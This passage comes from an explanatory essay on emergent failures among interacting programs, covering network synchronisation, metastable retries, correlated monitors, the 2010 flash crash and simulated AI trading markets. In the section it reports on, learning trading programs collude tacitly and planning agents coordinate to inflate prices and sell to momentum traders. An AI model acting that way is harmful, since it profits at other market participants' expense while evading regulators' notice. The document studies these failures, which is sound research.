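|---|---|---|
| Thrashing | A computer spends most of its time sharing out a resource and little on useful work | Three programs each need 4 gigabytes of memory on a machine with 10. Any two run well, but with all three the machine keeps moving data to and from the disk |
| Unwanted synchronisation | Independent activities fall into step | Machines that each send a message every 30 seconds end up sending them all at once |
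| Oscillation | The system swings between states without settling | Navigation programs direct drivers from a busy road to a quiet one, which fills up, so the programs direct them back |
| Deadlock | Programs wait for one another in a circle | Two warehouse robots each wait for the floor space the other occupies |
| Livelock | Programs stay active but make no progress | Two robots meet in an aisle and keep sidestepping to the same side |
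| Phase change | A small change in size or load abruptly alters the behaviour of the whole | A network runs smoothly until someone adds one more machine |

Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, a set of comments on the paper from a university course, complains that Mogul supports his case "only anecdotally". The criticism is fair, because the catalogue helps an engineer recognise a pattern but doesn't show how often each type occurs. The types also overlap. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) distinguishes deadlock, livelock and oscillation but describes how a fix for deadlock can produce oscillation. The control program frees two stuck robots by reversing which one waits for the other, but this causes a second deadlock, and resolving that one restores the first. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a monitor that looks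 for robots standing still will find a deadlock but miss a livelock.

Routers, the machines that direct traffic across a network, are a well-documented case of synchronisation. Each router uses a timer to send its neighbours regular updates about the routes it knows. Floyd and Jacobson (1994), in *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, modelled routers that restart their timers only after they have dealt with any update that arrived while they were preparing their own. If two routers' updates happen to overlap, the routers finish at about the same moment, restart their timers together and overlap again in the next round. Other routers join the cluster as their timers drift into it. Floyd and Jacobson found that adding a single router generally turns completely unsynchronised traffic into completely synchronised traffic. Adding enough random variation to each timer prevents synchronisation.

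Mogul's examples also include the "capture" of an Ethernet cable, which early local networks shared among several machines. If two machines transmit at once, the messages collide, and each machine waits a random number of time slots before it tries again. It waits 0 or 1 slots after a message's first collision, 0 to 3 after the second, and 0 to 7 after the third. The machine that gets through starts a new count of collisions with its next message, while the loser's count continues. When they next collide, the winner draws from two values and the loser from four. Of the eight equally likely combinations, the winner goes first in five and the loser in one, and in the other two they collide again. If the loser fails once more, the odds against it at the following collision are 13 to 1. Both machines follow the same rule, which looks fair, but one of them gets most of the cable. Nothing crashes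 and no message is corrupted in the end, and Rushby observes that most of Mogul's examples likewise involve a loss of speed or fairness instead of outright failure.

A safeguard can itself cause failures. Internet routers used route flap damping, which temporarily ignores a route that keeps appearing and disappearing. But after one real change, routers may pass on several temporary alternatives while they search for a new path. A router further away can wrongly treat this search as instability and suppress a route that works. Mao, Govindan and colleagues showed in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* that damping could make the network take significantly longer to settle.

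Some emergent failures continue after their trigger is gone. Suppose an online service can answer 1,000 requests a second and its customers' programs send 700. A program that gets no answer within a second tries again, up to twice. If the service stops for a few seconds, every request goes out three times, which makes 2,100 a second. When the service comes back, it receives more than twice the requests it can handle, most of them expire in the queue, and the retries continue. Engineers call this a metastable failure. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes it as an emergent property that feedback loops sustain across "individually correct components", and says it can arise when engineers combine systems that would each return to a good state by themselves. Restarting the service does not help because the retries are still arriving, so the customers' programs have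 to send fewer requests for a while.

### Emergent or merely unexpected

Mogul defines emergence as behaviour that nobody can predict by analysis "at any level simpler than that of the system as a whole", as quoted in *Emergent (Mis)behavior* (2010). The blog's author, a programmer whose bond-trading software kept seizing up under heavy load, remarks that Mogul leaves open whether emergence is a property of the system or only reflects what the engineers don't know.

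The philosopher Mark Bedau defines emergence in a way that would make it a property of the system. He calls behaviour weakly emergent if one can derive it from the parts and their rules, but only by simulating them step by step. Rushby doubts that this definition adds much. He restates it as the claim that no accurate description of the system is simpler than the system itself, and suspects that the label just covers behaviour that current theories do not explain. On this view, behaviour stops being emergent when somebody works out the mathematics. For example, traffic jams that form without any obstacle looked emergent until better models of driving predicted them.

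Rushby's doubt doesn't hold for every system. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can determine whether a given pattern will ever appear in it, and no better theory will remove that obstacle. But the proof doesn't rule out predicting particular patterns, and many are easy to predict. An engineer who has failed to find a shortcut can't tell from that alone whether one exists.

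Unpredictability seems the wrong test for the failures in this section. A one-line formula gives the price of the fly book on any day, and an inequality determines whether a line of identical cruise controls will amplify a slowdown, so a definition that required unpredictability would exclude the two clearest examples. *Emergent Properties*, a set of notes by a self-declared reductionist, separates emergence from unpredictability. In the weakest sense, an emergent property arises from the interaction of lower-level things, none of which has it, as the pressure of a gas arises from molecules. A stronger sense adds that no one could have predicted the property from knowledge of the parts. The definition of emergent failure needs only the weaker sense, and whether anyone could have foreseen the failure is a separate question, as it is for bad design.

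In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues look for a more definite criterion in the structure of the system. They point to a causal loop in which the parts produce the behaviour of the whole and the whole then constrains the parts. For instance, cars form a traffic jam, and the jam limits how fast each car can go. Such a loop exists whether or not anybody expects it. This criterion fits the braking wave, the booksellers and the crash of 6 May 2010, which Kopetz and colleagues mention, but it is narrower than the definition used here, because some programs fail together without influencing one another. Chiodo and Müller reserve "emergent" for collective behaviour like that of a flock of starlings and call their own cases "algorithmic collisions".

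Gomez's more practical objection is that people who write software, unlike ants and drivers, generally have a view of the whole system, so a failure to predict its behaviour is "not conceptually different from just building a buggy system". James Tavares, another student in the same collection, similarly thought that someone should just fix the bug in many of Mogul's examples. Their objection is reasonable for software that one firm designs and runs. The owner of the bond-trading program could find and remove the bottleneck, so calling the hang emergent does not excuse leaving it unfixed.

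The objection is much weaker when nobody designed the whole system. Nobody designed profnath's and bordeebook's programs together, and neither seller could read the other's code. The National Infrastructure Commission's *Emergent failure in infrastructure systems* describes Britain's energy, transport, water and communications systems similarly. Different bodies operate them largely independently, and their interactions produce behaviour that none of the systems shows alone. Even if such a case has many faults, no one person is in a position to fix them.

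### Failing together without a loop

Programs that never exchange a message can still act at the same moment if they read the same signal. Chiodo and Müller imagine electricity companies that remotely switch on their customers' appliances and car chargers at night, when demand is lowest. This makes good use of spare capacity if one company does it, but if they all calculate from the same demand figures that 2 a.m. is the best time, a vast number of devices start at once.

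Suppose the grid has 2 gigawatts to spare at 2 a.m. and five companies each control 200,000 car chargers that draw 7 kilowatts apiece. One company's chargers add 1.4 gigawatts, which the grid can supply, but all five companies' chargers add 7 gigawatts, three and a half times the spare capacity. British grid operators already cope with a surge when a popular television programme ends and viewers switch on their kettles, but they can read the broadcast schedule in advance, and no such schedule exists for the chargers. Better forecasting by each company would not help if it left out the other four, because more accurate programs would start the chargers at even closer times.

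Programs can also fail together because they are copies. Suppose three safety monitors check the same decision, each misses 1 dangerous case in 100, and harm follows only if all three miss it. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one dangerous case in a million (100 × 100 × 100). If all three run the same trained model on the same data, they miss the same cases, and the rate is 1 in 100, the same as with one monitor.

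Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. If the monitors differ but a tenth of each one's misses come from a weakness they all share, all three miss about 1 case in 1,000. That is ten times better than a single monitor but a thousand times worse than the rate calculated for independent ones. Buying the monitors from three companies would not guarantee independence, because the companies may have built on the same underlying model or trained on the same data. Researchers often call this dependence on one model a monoculture, after the farming of a single crop that one disease can wipe out.

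Shared failures also do more damage because engineers use the recovery procedures for them far less often, according to Brooker (2019). In large groups of computers, individual machines break down independently all the time, so engineers constantly see whether their procedures for those breakdowns work, while failures that hit many machines together are rarer.

Only some failures caused by monoculture are emergent. If each monitor's specification allows one miss in 100, every monitor can meet its specification while the combination falls short, and the failure is emergent. If the shared weakness makes the monitors violate their specification, the failure comes from ordinary bad design that copying has spread.

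The number of programs matters too. Each of *n* programs could interact with *n* − 1 others, but this counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten programs make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950 and 1,000 make 499,500. Chiodo and Müller conclude that halving the number of systems cuts the interactions to about a quarter. The formula is a rough guide at best. Most pairs never interact, since a program that prices books has no connection to one that charges cars. The formula also leaves out failures that need three programs, like the lost telephone call, and ten programs can form 120 groups of three.

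### Why separate tests miss these failures

When a developer tests a program alone, the test supplies the inputs, and the program's outputs don't affect later inputs. A test of profnath's program would correctly confirm that it multiplies by 0.9983, and a test of bordeebook's that it multiplies by 1.270589. The danger comes from the product of the two, which takes effect only when each program's output becomes the other's input. More tests of the same kind, or a proof that each program always follows its rule, would not reveal it.

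Often the developer could not state the property to test for. Rushby describes engineers who verify every property they thought to require and then see the system fail on one they never considered, perhaps because it makes sense only for the whole system. For example, a collision can't be defined in terms of a brake or a steering motor alone, nor an overloaded grid in terms of a single car charger. Programs may also affect one another along routes that appear in no design, which Kopetz and colleagues call hidden channels. These usually run through the surroundings, as when one car slows and another car's sensor registers the change. The first car's designers may not know that anything is receiving the information.

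Testing the programs together works when the testers know which programs to include. Gunter and colleagues exposed string instability by driving seven cars in a line, and the bond-trading programmer caught his fault in a test rig before he understood it. But the test has to match the real system in size. If adding one router can make a network's routers synchronise, a trial with one router too few will miss the problem. The test also has to run for long enough, and the bond-trading programmer says that most projects lack the time and fix these problems after launch.

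Testers also cannot try every combination. *The Singularity Theory of Concurrent Programs* (2025), which treats deadlock and livelock as emergent properties of a program's whole execution, points out that the number of possible joint states grows exponentially with the number of processes. Ten programs with 100 states each have 10²⁰ joint states, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 3,200 years to check them all. Engineers can often use mathematical arguments to rule out large groups of states at once, but only for programs whose rules they know.

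Rushby says the US aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines because their parts may interact in unanticipated ways. An aircraft maker can at least list what is on board, but a bookseller or an electricity company usually has no list of the programs its own will interact with. Chiodo and Müller note that no comprehensive register of these programs exists.

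## What caused the flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, mostly within a few minutes. CNNMoney (2010) reported that this briefly erased $1 trillion of market value. Prices recovered most of the loss within about 20 minutes. Traders now use the term flash crash for any very fast, deep fall in prices followed by a quick recovery. This stock market crash is much harder to reconstruct than the two booksellers' pricing rules, which Michael Eisen could work out from a few days of prices, because thousands of traders took part and outsiders have never seen the rules their programs followed.

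The crash could in principle belong to any of the three categories. People often cite it as an example of programs failing together, but investigators have also blamed one badly designed program, and prosecutors have blamed a man who set out to mislead other traders.

### The afternoon's events

The fullest official account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. A futures contract fixes a price now for a trade that the parties settle later. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic platform. Each contract was worth about $55,000 on 6 May.

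Investors had been nervous about the debt crisis in Greece since the morning, and the Dow was already down by more than 300 points when the steep fall began. The times below are in New York time.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3%. High-frequency traders, who had been buying, sell about 2,000 contracts |
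| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's computers halt E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price steadies, and it soon begins to rise |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities take place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 |
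| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop |

The CFTC and SEC describe two liquidity crises, one in the E-mini and one in individual shares. The second was still under way when the E-mini began to recover. Many firms' systems had automatically paused trading when prices moved sharply, and some firms then traded less or withdrew. Firms that normally fill small investors' orders from their own holdings sent those orders to the exchanges instead. In some shares the only remaining offers were stub quotes, placeholder prices that dealers post when they do not want to trade. Market orders traded against these quotes, so a few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 p.m. price.

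Procter & Gamble's shares fell after the E-mini did, which ruled out an early theory about what started the crash. Several news reports had suggested that a trader set it off by typing too large a number into a sell order for Procter & Gamble shares.

The five-second halt came from a circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading when a measure passes a set limit. Many investors leave stop orders with an exchange, instructing it to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. The exchange's rule halted trading when a chain of these orders would have moved the E-mini by more than 6 index points. During the halt, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set the reopening price.

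Traders probably learned little about the value of 500 companies during the five-second halt, so the recovery suggests that the trading itself had driven the price down. But this is only one case, and the price may already have been low enough to attract buyers without a halt.

### The sell program and its feedback loop

The mutual fund company, which news reports identified as Waddell & Reed, used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how long the sale would take. Fund managers often tie a sale to volume because a busy market can usually absorb more. However, volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. If two programs pass the same contract back and forth ten times, volume rises by ten contracts without any new investor arriving.

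An example with invented numbers shows how this could speed up the selling. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves. The program sells 9% of that, or 900 contracts. High-frequency traders buy them, and each contract changes hands four more times within the minute. These trades add 900 × 5 = 4,500 to the volume, bringing it to 14,500. In the next minute, the program therefore sells 1,305. With the same amount of reselling, volume reaches 16,525, and the program then sells 1,487. Its sales per minute have risen by about 65% in two steps, although the fund's total order is no larger.

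As with the booksellers, a multiplier determines whether the loop settles or grows. If each contract the program sells leads to *m* trades, counting the first sale, every extra contract sold in one minute adds 0.09*m* contracts to the next minute's sales. In the illustration, *m* is 5 and the multiplier is 0.45, so sales level off at about 1,636 a minute. If *m* were above about 11, the multiplier would exceed 1 and sales would keep growing until the program had sold everything. Nobody has published the real value of *m*. The 27,000 contracts traded for a net purchase of 200 are evidence of heavy reselling, but they cover only 14 seconds, and much of that trading may have been unrelated to the fund's sales.

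The fund company's history is better evidence against the program. According to the CFTC and SEC, the company had carried out a sale of similar size within the previous year, using both manual trading and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours and no crash followed, whereas on 6 May the program sold the same number in about 20 minutes.

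CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, objected to the emphasis on this one order. It described the sale as a genuine hedge by an institution with a $75 billion portfolio, and calculated that the contracts made up 1.3% of the E-minis traded that day and less than 9% of those traded while the program ran. The second figure does not show that the order was harmless, because the program was designed to keep to a 9% share of trading and would have had roughly that share whether it sold slowly or dangerously fast.

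The 1.3% figure is a better argument, but it compares the order with the whole day's trading rather than with what the market could absorb in 20 minutes. Kyle and Obizhaeva's *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* examines five crashes, including those of 1929, 1987 and 2010, and compares the orders behind them with large orders that institutions routinely trade. When time is measured by the pace of trading in each market rather than by the clock, order imbalances that look small were outliers big enough to cause a crash.

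A more serious objection to blaming the program alone is that it sold fastest while the price was rising. It had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, or roughly 2,600 a minute, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, at more than twice that rate. If fast selling were enough to crash the market, the second half of the sale should have done more damage than the first. Whether a given rate of selling caused a crash must have depended on how many others were willing to buy.

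Analysts also disagree about how forcefully the program sold. The data firm Nanex argued that it never placed an order that would trade immediately against a waiting buy order, which would mean it only offered contracts and waited for buyers to accept. But *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reports that a later study of the seller's trades found half of its sell orders to be market orders, which trade immediately. If so, the program used up waiting buy orders, though less quickly than its total sales suggest.

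### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues used exchange records that identified the account on each side of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They first looked for intermediaries, accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but kept their holdings small and ended the day with almost none. They classified the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, as market makers. They based the classification on the three days before the crash, so unusual behaviour on 6 May did not change an account's group.

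These firms could not absorb the fund's order. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never more than 1,500. But while the price was falling, long-term investors as a group sold about 34,000 more contracts than they bought. Intermediaries can cover only a small imbalance between sellers and buyers, and this one was several times larger than any they had carried on the preceding days.

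The study then tested whether the crash had changed the firms' behaviour. For each second, the researchers related the change in a group's holdings to the price changes in that second and the previous 20, and checked whether this relationship was different while prices were falling. It was different for the market makers, but for the high-frequency traders only one of the price terms differed significantly. This does not prove that the high-frequency traders' behaviour stayed the same, but it is evidence against the idea that their programs malfunctioned.

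The firms did play a part, because their usual behaviour could do harm in a falling market. On the three normal days, they made about 34% of all sales that filled existing buy orders at the best price, but 55% of those sales for the last 100 contracts before that price fell. They followed a similar pattern on 6 May. Just before the halt, as the price dropped further, they also sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier.

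Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in a 2011 draft that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse, and wrote in a 2014 draft that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". In the 2017 article, Kirilenko and colleagues kept the finding that the traders' behaviour did not change but made no causal claim, since prices and holdings affect each other. The study is not independent support for the official account of the futures market, because the regulators based part of that account on the study's first version.

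The firms' programs apparently behaved on 6 May as they did every day, and their owners had presumably never intended them to hold tens of thousands of contracts in a crisis. This suggests that the crash is better classified as the result of an interaction than of a fault in those programs.

### A broken link between two markets

Since the intermediaries bought so little, other traders must have bought most of the fund's contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues find that these buyers were mainly traders who move in and out of larger positions, many of them probably engaged in arbitrage, which means buying something and selling an equivalent at a higher price. The usual equivalent of the E-mini is SPY, a fund whose shares track the same index and trade on the stock exchanges. A trader who buys the E-mini in Chicago and sells SPY in New York pulls the two prices together. The trade also passes selling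 pressure from one market to the other, which is how the CFTC and SEC explain why the fall spread from futures to shares.

*The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) suggests that the opposite problem, a breakdown of this arbitrage, made the crash worse. Without arbitrage, someone selling in Chicago has to rely on buyers there instead of drawing on buyers in both markets. According to an account of the research in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, one could at one point buy the E-mini for more than 1% less than the price at which one could sell SPY. Normally, arbitrage programs would compete for a profit of that size almost at once.

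The two explanations are compatible if the link worked at first, spreading the fall to shares, and then failed while the fund still had most of its contracts to sell. The fund helped cause the crash but was also harmed by it. Using the fund's trades, the researchers estimate that its haste cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of the value of the order.

Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", and the direction of cause is uncertain. The arbitrageurs may have stopped because prices were already moving too wildly to trust, in which case the crash caused the halt in arbitrage, which then deepened the crash. Some firms also received delayed quotes from the New York Stock Exchange that carried current time stamps, so at least part of the distrust was reasonable. Either way, this explanation depends on how firms interact. It is sensible for one firm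 to stop trading when it doubts its data, but if many firms do so at once, nobody is left to keep the prices aligned.

### Was there a warning in the order flow?

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010) argue in *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'* that the trouble began hours and even days before the fund's sale. Their explanation starts from the fact that market makers tend to lose money when they buy from someone with better information about where the price is heading. Orders are called "toxic" when many of them come from these better-informed traders, and market makers who suspect this may leave the market.

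Nobody can observe traders' information directly, so Easley and colleagues use a measure called VPIN, which they describe further in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*. They divide trading into blocks of equal volume instead of equal time, estimate how much of each block came from eager buyers and how much from eager sellers, and take the difference as a share of the block. VPIN is the average of these shares over recent blocks. A block of 1,000 contracts scores 0 if 500 come from each side, and 0.6 if 800 come from eager sellers and 200 from eager buyers. They report that VPIN rose before the crash, and argue that the crash might not have happened if the firms providing liquidity had stayed in the market.

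Andersen and Bondarenko, in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN and found that it peaked after the crash, not before. They also found that it predicted short-term price swings poorly, and they attribute most of its apparent success to the way the formula works. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014), in a rejoinder with the same main title, reply that their critics attacked a method they don't recommend. Part of the dispute is over how to sort trades into purchases and sales, which affects the value of VPIN.

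Whether VPIN peaked before or after the crash matters to anyone who hopes to use it as an alarm, since a peak afterwards would have come too late. It matters less for explaining the crash, because an earlier rise would show only that the market was becoming fragile, not what finally made it collapse. Even if liquidity providers could have prevented the crash by staying in the market, that wouldn't mean their programs were defective. Each firm protects itself by leaving, and the harm comes from many firms leaving together.

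### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Singh Sarao with 22 criminal counts, including fraud and market manipulation. Sarao was a British trader who worked from his parents' house in west London. Prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders or their programs.

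Spoofing works because traders can see part of the queue of waiting orders. In the E-mini market, the exchange publishes the quantities on offer at the ten nearest price levels on each side, but not who placed the orders. If sell orders suddenly increase, other programs may predict that the price is about to fall and lower their own prices. Sarao modified commercial trading software to place large sell orders a little above the current price and move them whenever the price moved, so that they stayed visible but were unlikely to trade. He could profit from the price movements these orders encouraged.

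On 6 May his program ran for more than two hours, with false orders worth up to about $200 million. Prosecutors said that these made up between a fifth and nearly a third of all sell orders waiting in the E-mini market, and that the program replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. They claimed that he contributed to the imbalance between sell and buy orders, which contributed to the crash, but not that he caused the crash alone. The CFTC, which brought a parallel civil case, called him "at least significantly responsible for the order imbalances".

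Sarao fought extradition and lost. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty in Chicago to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and agreed to forfeit about $12.9 million. In January 2020 the judge sentenced him to the four months he had already served in a British prison and a year of home confinement. Prosecutors had asked for no more prison time because he had helped them with other investigations. Neither offence requires proof that the deception caused a crash, and because Sarao pleaded guilty, no jury examined whether his had caused this one.

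The timing makes a strong version of that claim hard to defend. Sarao switched the program off at about 2:40, a minute before the steepest part of the fall, so his false orders were no longer in the queue when buyers disappeared. They could still have had a delayed effect, by lowering the price earlier or by persuading other firms to leave, but that is much harder to show. He had also used similar methods on other days when no crash followed. His orders were worth about a twentieth of what the fund sold, though a visible order can influence many programs without being filled.

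The early research can't establish whether false orders contributed to the crash, because Kirilenko and colleagues used records of completed trades. A false order that works as intended never trades, so it doesn't appear in those records. Finding such orders requires the full stream of messages in which traders place, change and cancel orders, and even that would not show how other firms' programs processed them.

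If Sarao's orders were necessary for the crash, it was an adversarial failure, although his goal was unusual for an attacker. He wanted small, profitable price movements, not a market collapse, and he probably could not have predicted one.

### Necessary causes, contributing causes and open disputes

A cause was necessary if the crash would not have happened without it. Researchers can't rerun the afternoon with one trader removed, or simulate it faithfully without the trading programs' code, so the best available test is to compare the crash with similar occasions when prices did not collapse.

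By that standard, a very large, very fast sale was probably necessary. The same company's earlier sale was about as large but much slower, and it caused no crash. A shortage of buyers was probably necessary too, since the program sold even faster after the halt without driving the price down again. These comparisons are imperfect, because the market was calmer during the earlier sale and the price was already much lower after the halt. They still suggest that the crash required both the sale and other traders' reactions to it. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) also concluded in *Crash Cart*, his statement on the official findings, that there was "no one culprit".

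The evidence mostly suggests that the other causes were contributing factors. Worries about Greece made buyers cautious, but investors are often nervous without the market crashing. The high-frequency traders' resales pushed the price down further and may have sped up the sell program through its volume rule. The broken arbitrage probably deepened the fall in futures, and the automatic withdrawals from the stock market help explain why some shares fell to a penny. Sarao may have made the market more fragile beforehand, but the crash would probably have happened without his orders.

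Bad design explains the fund's own loss, but it is less convincing as an explanation for the crash of the whole market. The program was told to sell $4.1 billion of contracts at any price. The fund's managers presumably did not want to give away $100 million or more, so a specification without a price limit poorly expressed what they wanted. But if other traders in the illustration had exchanged a steady 10,000 contracts a minute and never resold what the program sold them, the program would have sold about 990 a minute and taken some 76 minutes to finish. It sold faster only when other programs' reactions raised the trading volume.

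The fund's loss can therefore count as bad design, while the market crash is better classified as an emergent failure to which one badly designed program contributed. This classification would change if evidence showed that the program's orders alone exhausted the buyers, or that Sarao's orders drove them away. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash*, written while Sarao was fighting extradition, says "we still only have theories", and his later guilty plea did not establish what caused the crash.

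Generalising from one afternoon about who starts flash crashes is also risky. *HFTs and Flash Events Trading Activity and Liquidity Dynamics around MFCs* describes a study by Bellia and colleagues (2018) of 65 flash crashes in 37 large French shares during 2013. In that sample, high-frequency traders triggered about 70% of the crashes, sold more as prices fell, and did not help the recovery.

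## Markets of learning programs, and how joint failures are prevented or stopped

Unlike the trading programs of 6 May 2010, which followed rules that people had written, a learning program works out its own rule from its profits and losses. When several such programs trade in one market, each one's results depend on what the others have learned, so testing each program separately is even less informative than it would have been for the two booksellers' programs. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, adds that market data do not show which traders use which algorithms, and economists have no established theory of how these algorithms interact. Researchers therefore study them mostly in simulated markets.

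### Thirty programs and one fund

*Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, puts AI programs in the place of a mutual fund's investors. Each program decides whether to redeem its share (take its money out now) or stay until the fund's investments mature.

The fund has 50 investors, 20 of whom never redeem. Each of the other 30 receives 1 for redeeming. To raise that 1 in a hurry the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the loss falls on the investors who stay. If *W* investors redeem, each one who stays receives

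(50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*) × 2*θ*

where *θ*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strong the fund's investments are. At *θ* = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody else redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and only 0.79 if all 29 others do.

When *θ* is below 0.5, staying pays less than redeeming even if everyone stays. When it is above about 0.76 (Anand and colleagues give 0.77), staying pays more even if everyone else redeems. Between these values there are two stable outcomes. Either everyone stays, which is better for all, or everyone redeems because everyone else is redeeming.

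The experiment compared two kinds of program. A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimated payoffs, one for each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate but sometimes explores by choosing at random. Afterwards it moves the estimate for the chosen action a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × payoff

Each Q-learning program played 500,000 rounds, exploring less over time, and its only information about the game was its payoffs. The other investors were separate calls to one language model, DeepSeek's R1, which received a written description of the game, including the formula, and chose without any practice.

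As the only active investor, a program of either kind switched from redeeming to staying at about *θ* = 0.5, as it should. With 30 programs, the Q-learning investors all redeemed below 0.558 and all stayed above it. That is the level at which staying becomes more profitable than redeeming if every other investor decides by tossing a coin. At 0.55, each redeemed and received 1, although each would have received 1.10 if all had stayed.

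In the middle range, some of the language-model investors redeemed and others stayed. In their written reasoning, they correctly calculated how many redemptions would make staying unprofitable, but they made different assumptions about the other investors. Some assumed that everyone would see the advantage of staying, while others planned for the worst case. The prompts were identical, so tiny numerical differences between the calls were enough to produce these different assumptions.

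Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default by having the fund pay 2 with probability *θ* and otherwise nothing, which left the average payoff unchanged. The language model's choices hardly changed. The Q-learning programs kept redeeming up to about *θ* = 0.85, even though staying was the better choice there whatever the others did.

This happens because recent losses weigh heavily on the estimates. Suppose *θ* is 0.8 and everyone stays. Staying pays 1.6 on average, while redeeming always pays 1. If a program's estimate for staying is 1.6, five defaults in a row reduce it to 1.6 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.94, and the program switches to redeeming. The chance of five defaults in any five rounds is 1 in 3,125, but such a run becomes likely over a long training period. After the switch, the program tries staying only when it explores, which by the end it does less than 1% of the time, so the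 estimate has few chances to recover. Some economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

Variations of the experiment support this explanation. When a defaulting fund still paid 0.75 and the average payoff stayed the same, the threshold for switching to staying was about 20 percentage points lower. Programs that gave less weight to each new payoff took longer to drift towards redeeming.

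The excess redemptions under default risk are only partly an emergent failure. The arithmetic above doesn't require a second program, so a single program could presumably make the same mistake, and 30 copies would repeat it. The mistake comes from faulty training, and its effects are worse because each redemption lowers the payoff for those who stay. The redemptions between 0.5 and 0.558 in the game without defaults are a clearer case of emergent failure, because a program on its own would have stayed.

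*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a summary for general readers, suggests that stability may depend as much on the design of AI investors as on economic conditions. The experiment shows that design can matter, but not how much it matters in a real market. It used one language model, a simple form of Q-learning and a fund with no human staff who might intervene, and it never mixed the two kinds of program. The wording of the prompt also mattered, as the language model less often chose the equivalent of redeeming when the researchers described the same game without mentioning a fund or investors.

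### Programs that profit together

Learning programs can also coordinate in a way that benefits them and harms everyone else. In an influential early demonstration, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices in a simple simulated market. The programs reliably learned to collude, keeping prices above the competitive level, even though they could not communicate.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji looked for the same behaviour in a simulated financial market. The speculators were learning programs that had information about an asset's value. A speculator profits by trading on such information, but heavy trading moves the price towards the true value and leaves less profit for everyone. If all the speculators trade cautiously, each earns more in the long run. The programs often reached this outcome, and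 Goldstein describes two ways they did so.

When prices contained little random noise, the programs learned a form of punishment. If one traded too heavily, the price moved past a threshold and the others responded by trading aggressively. To illustrate why this can work, suppose a program earns 10 a round while all hold back, 14 in a round when it alone trades heavily, and 6 a round while the others punish it. Trading heavily gains it 4 once but loses it 4 in each round of punishment, so it loses money overall if the punishment lasts more than one round. When prices were noisy, the cause was closer to the hot stove effect. A few bad results led the programs to abandon aggressive trading too early, and their caution happened to be profitable. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

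In the newest work in this series, Dou's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), the programs can plan. The simulations also add investors who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. Speculators that could anticipate the effects of their trades learned to push a price up together, draw in these followers, and then sell. They did so when the followers traded strongly enough, even though such coordination should be difficult. Once the price is high, each speculator gains by selling before the others, and if no bubble forms, the others have little with which to punish a defector. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, October 2026) presented the research to a wider audience.

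Collusion and joint failure differ in who loses. The Q-learning investors in the fund hurt themselves, while the colluding speculators earned more and other traders paid for it. Both can arise from interaction between programs that each do what their owners specified. But a firm caught in a run on a fund has a reason to welcome outside help, and a firm whose programs collude does not. Regulators also find collusion harder to notice, because it can leave prices looking calm. (The manipulation in Dou's simulations does not, since it makes prices swing.)

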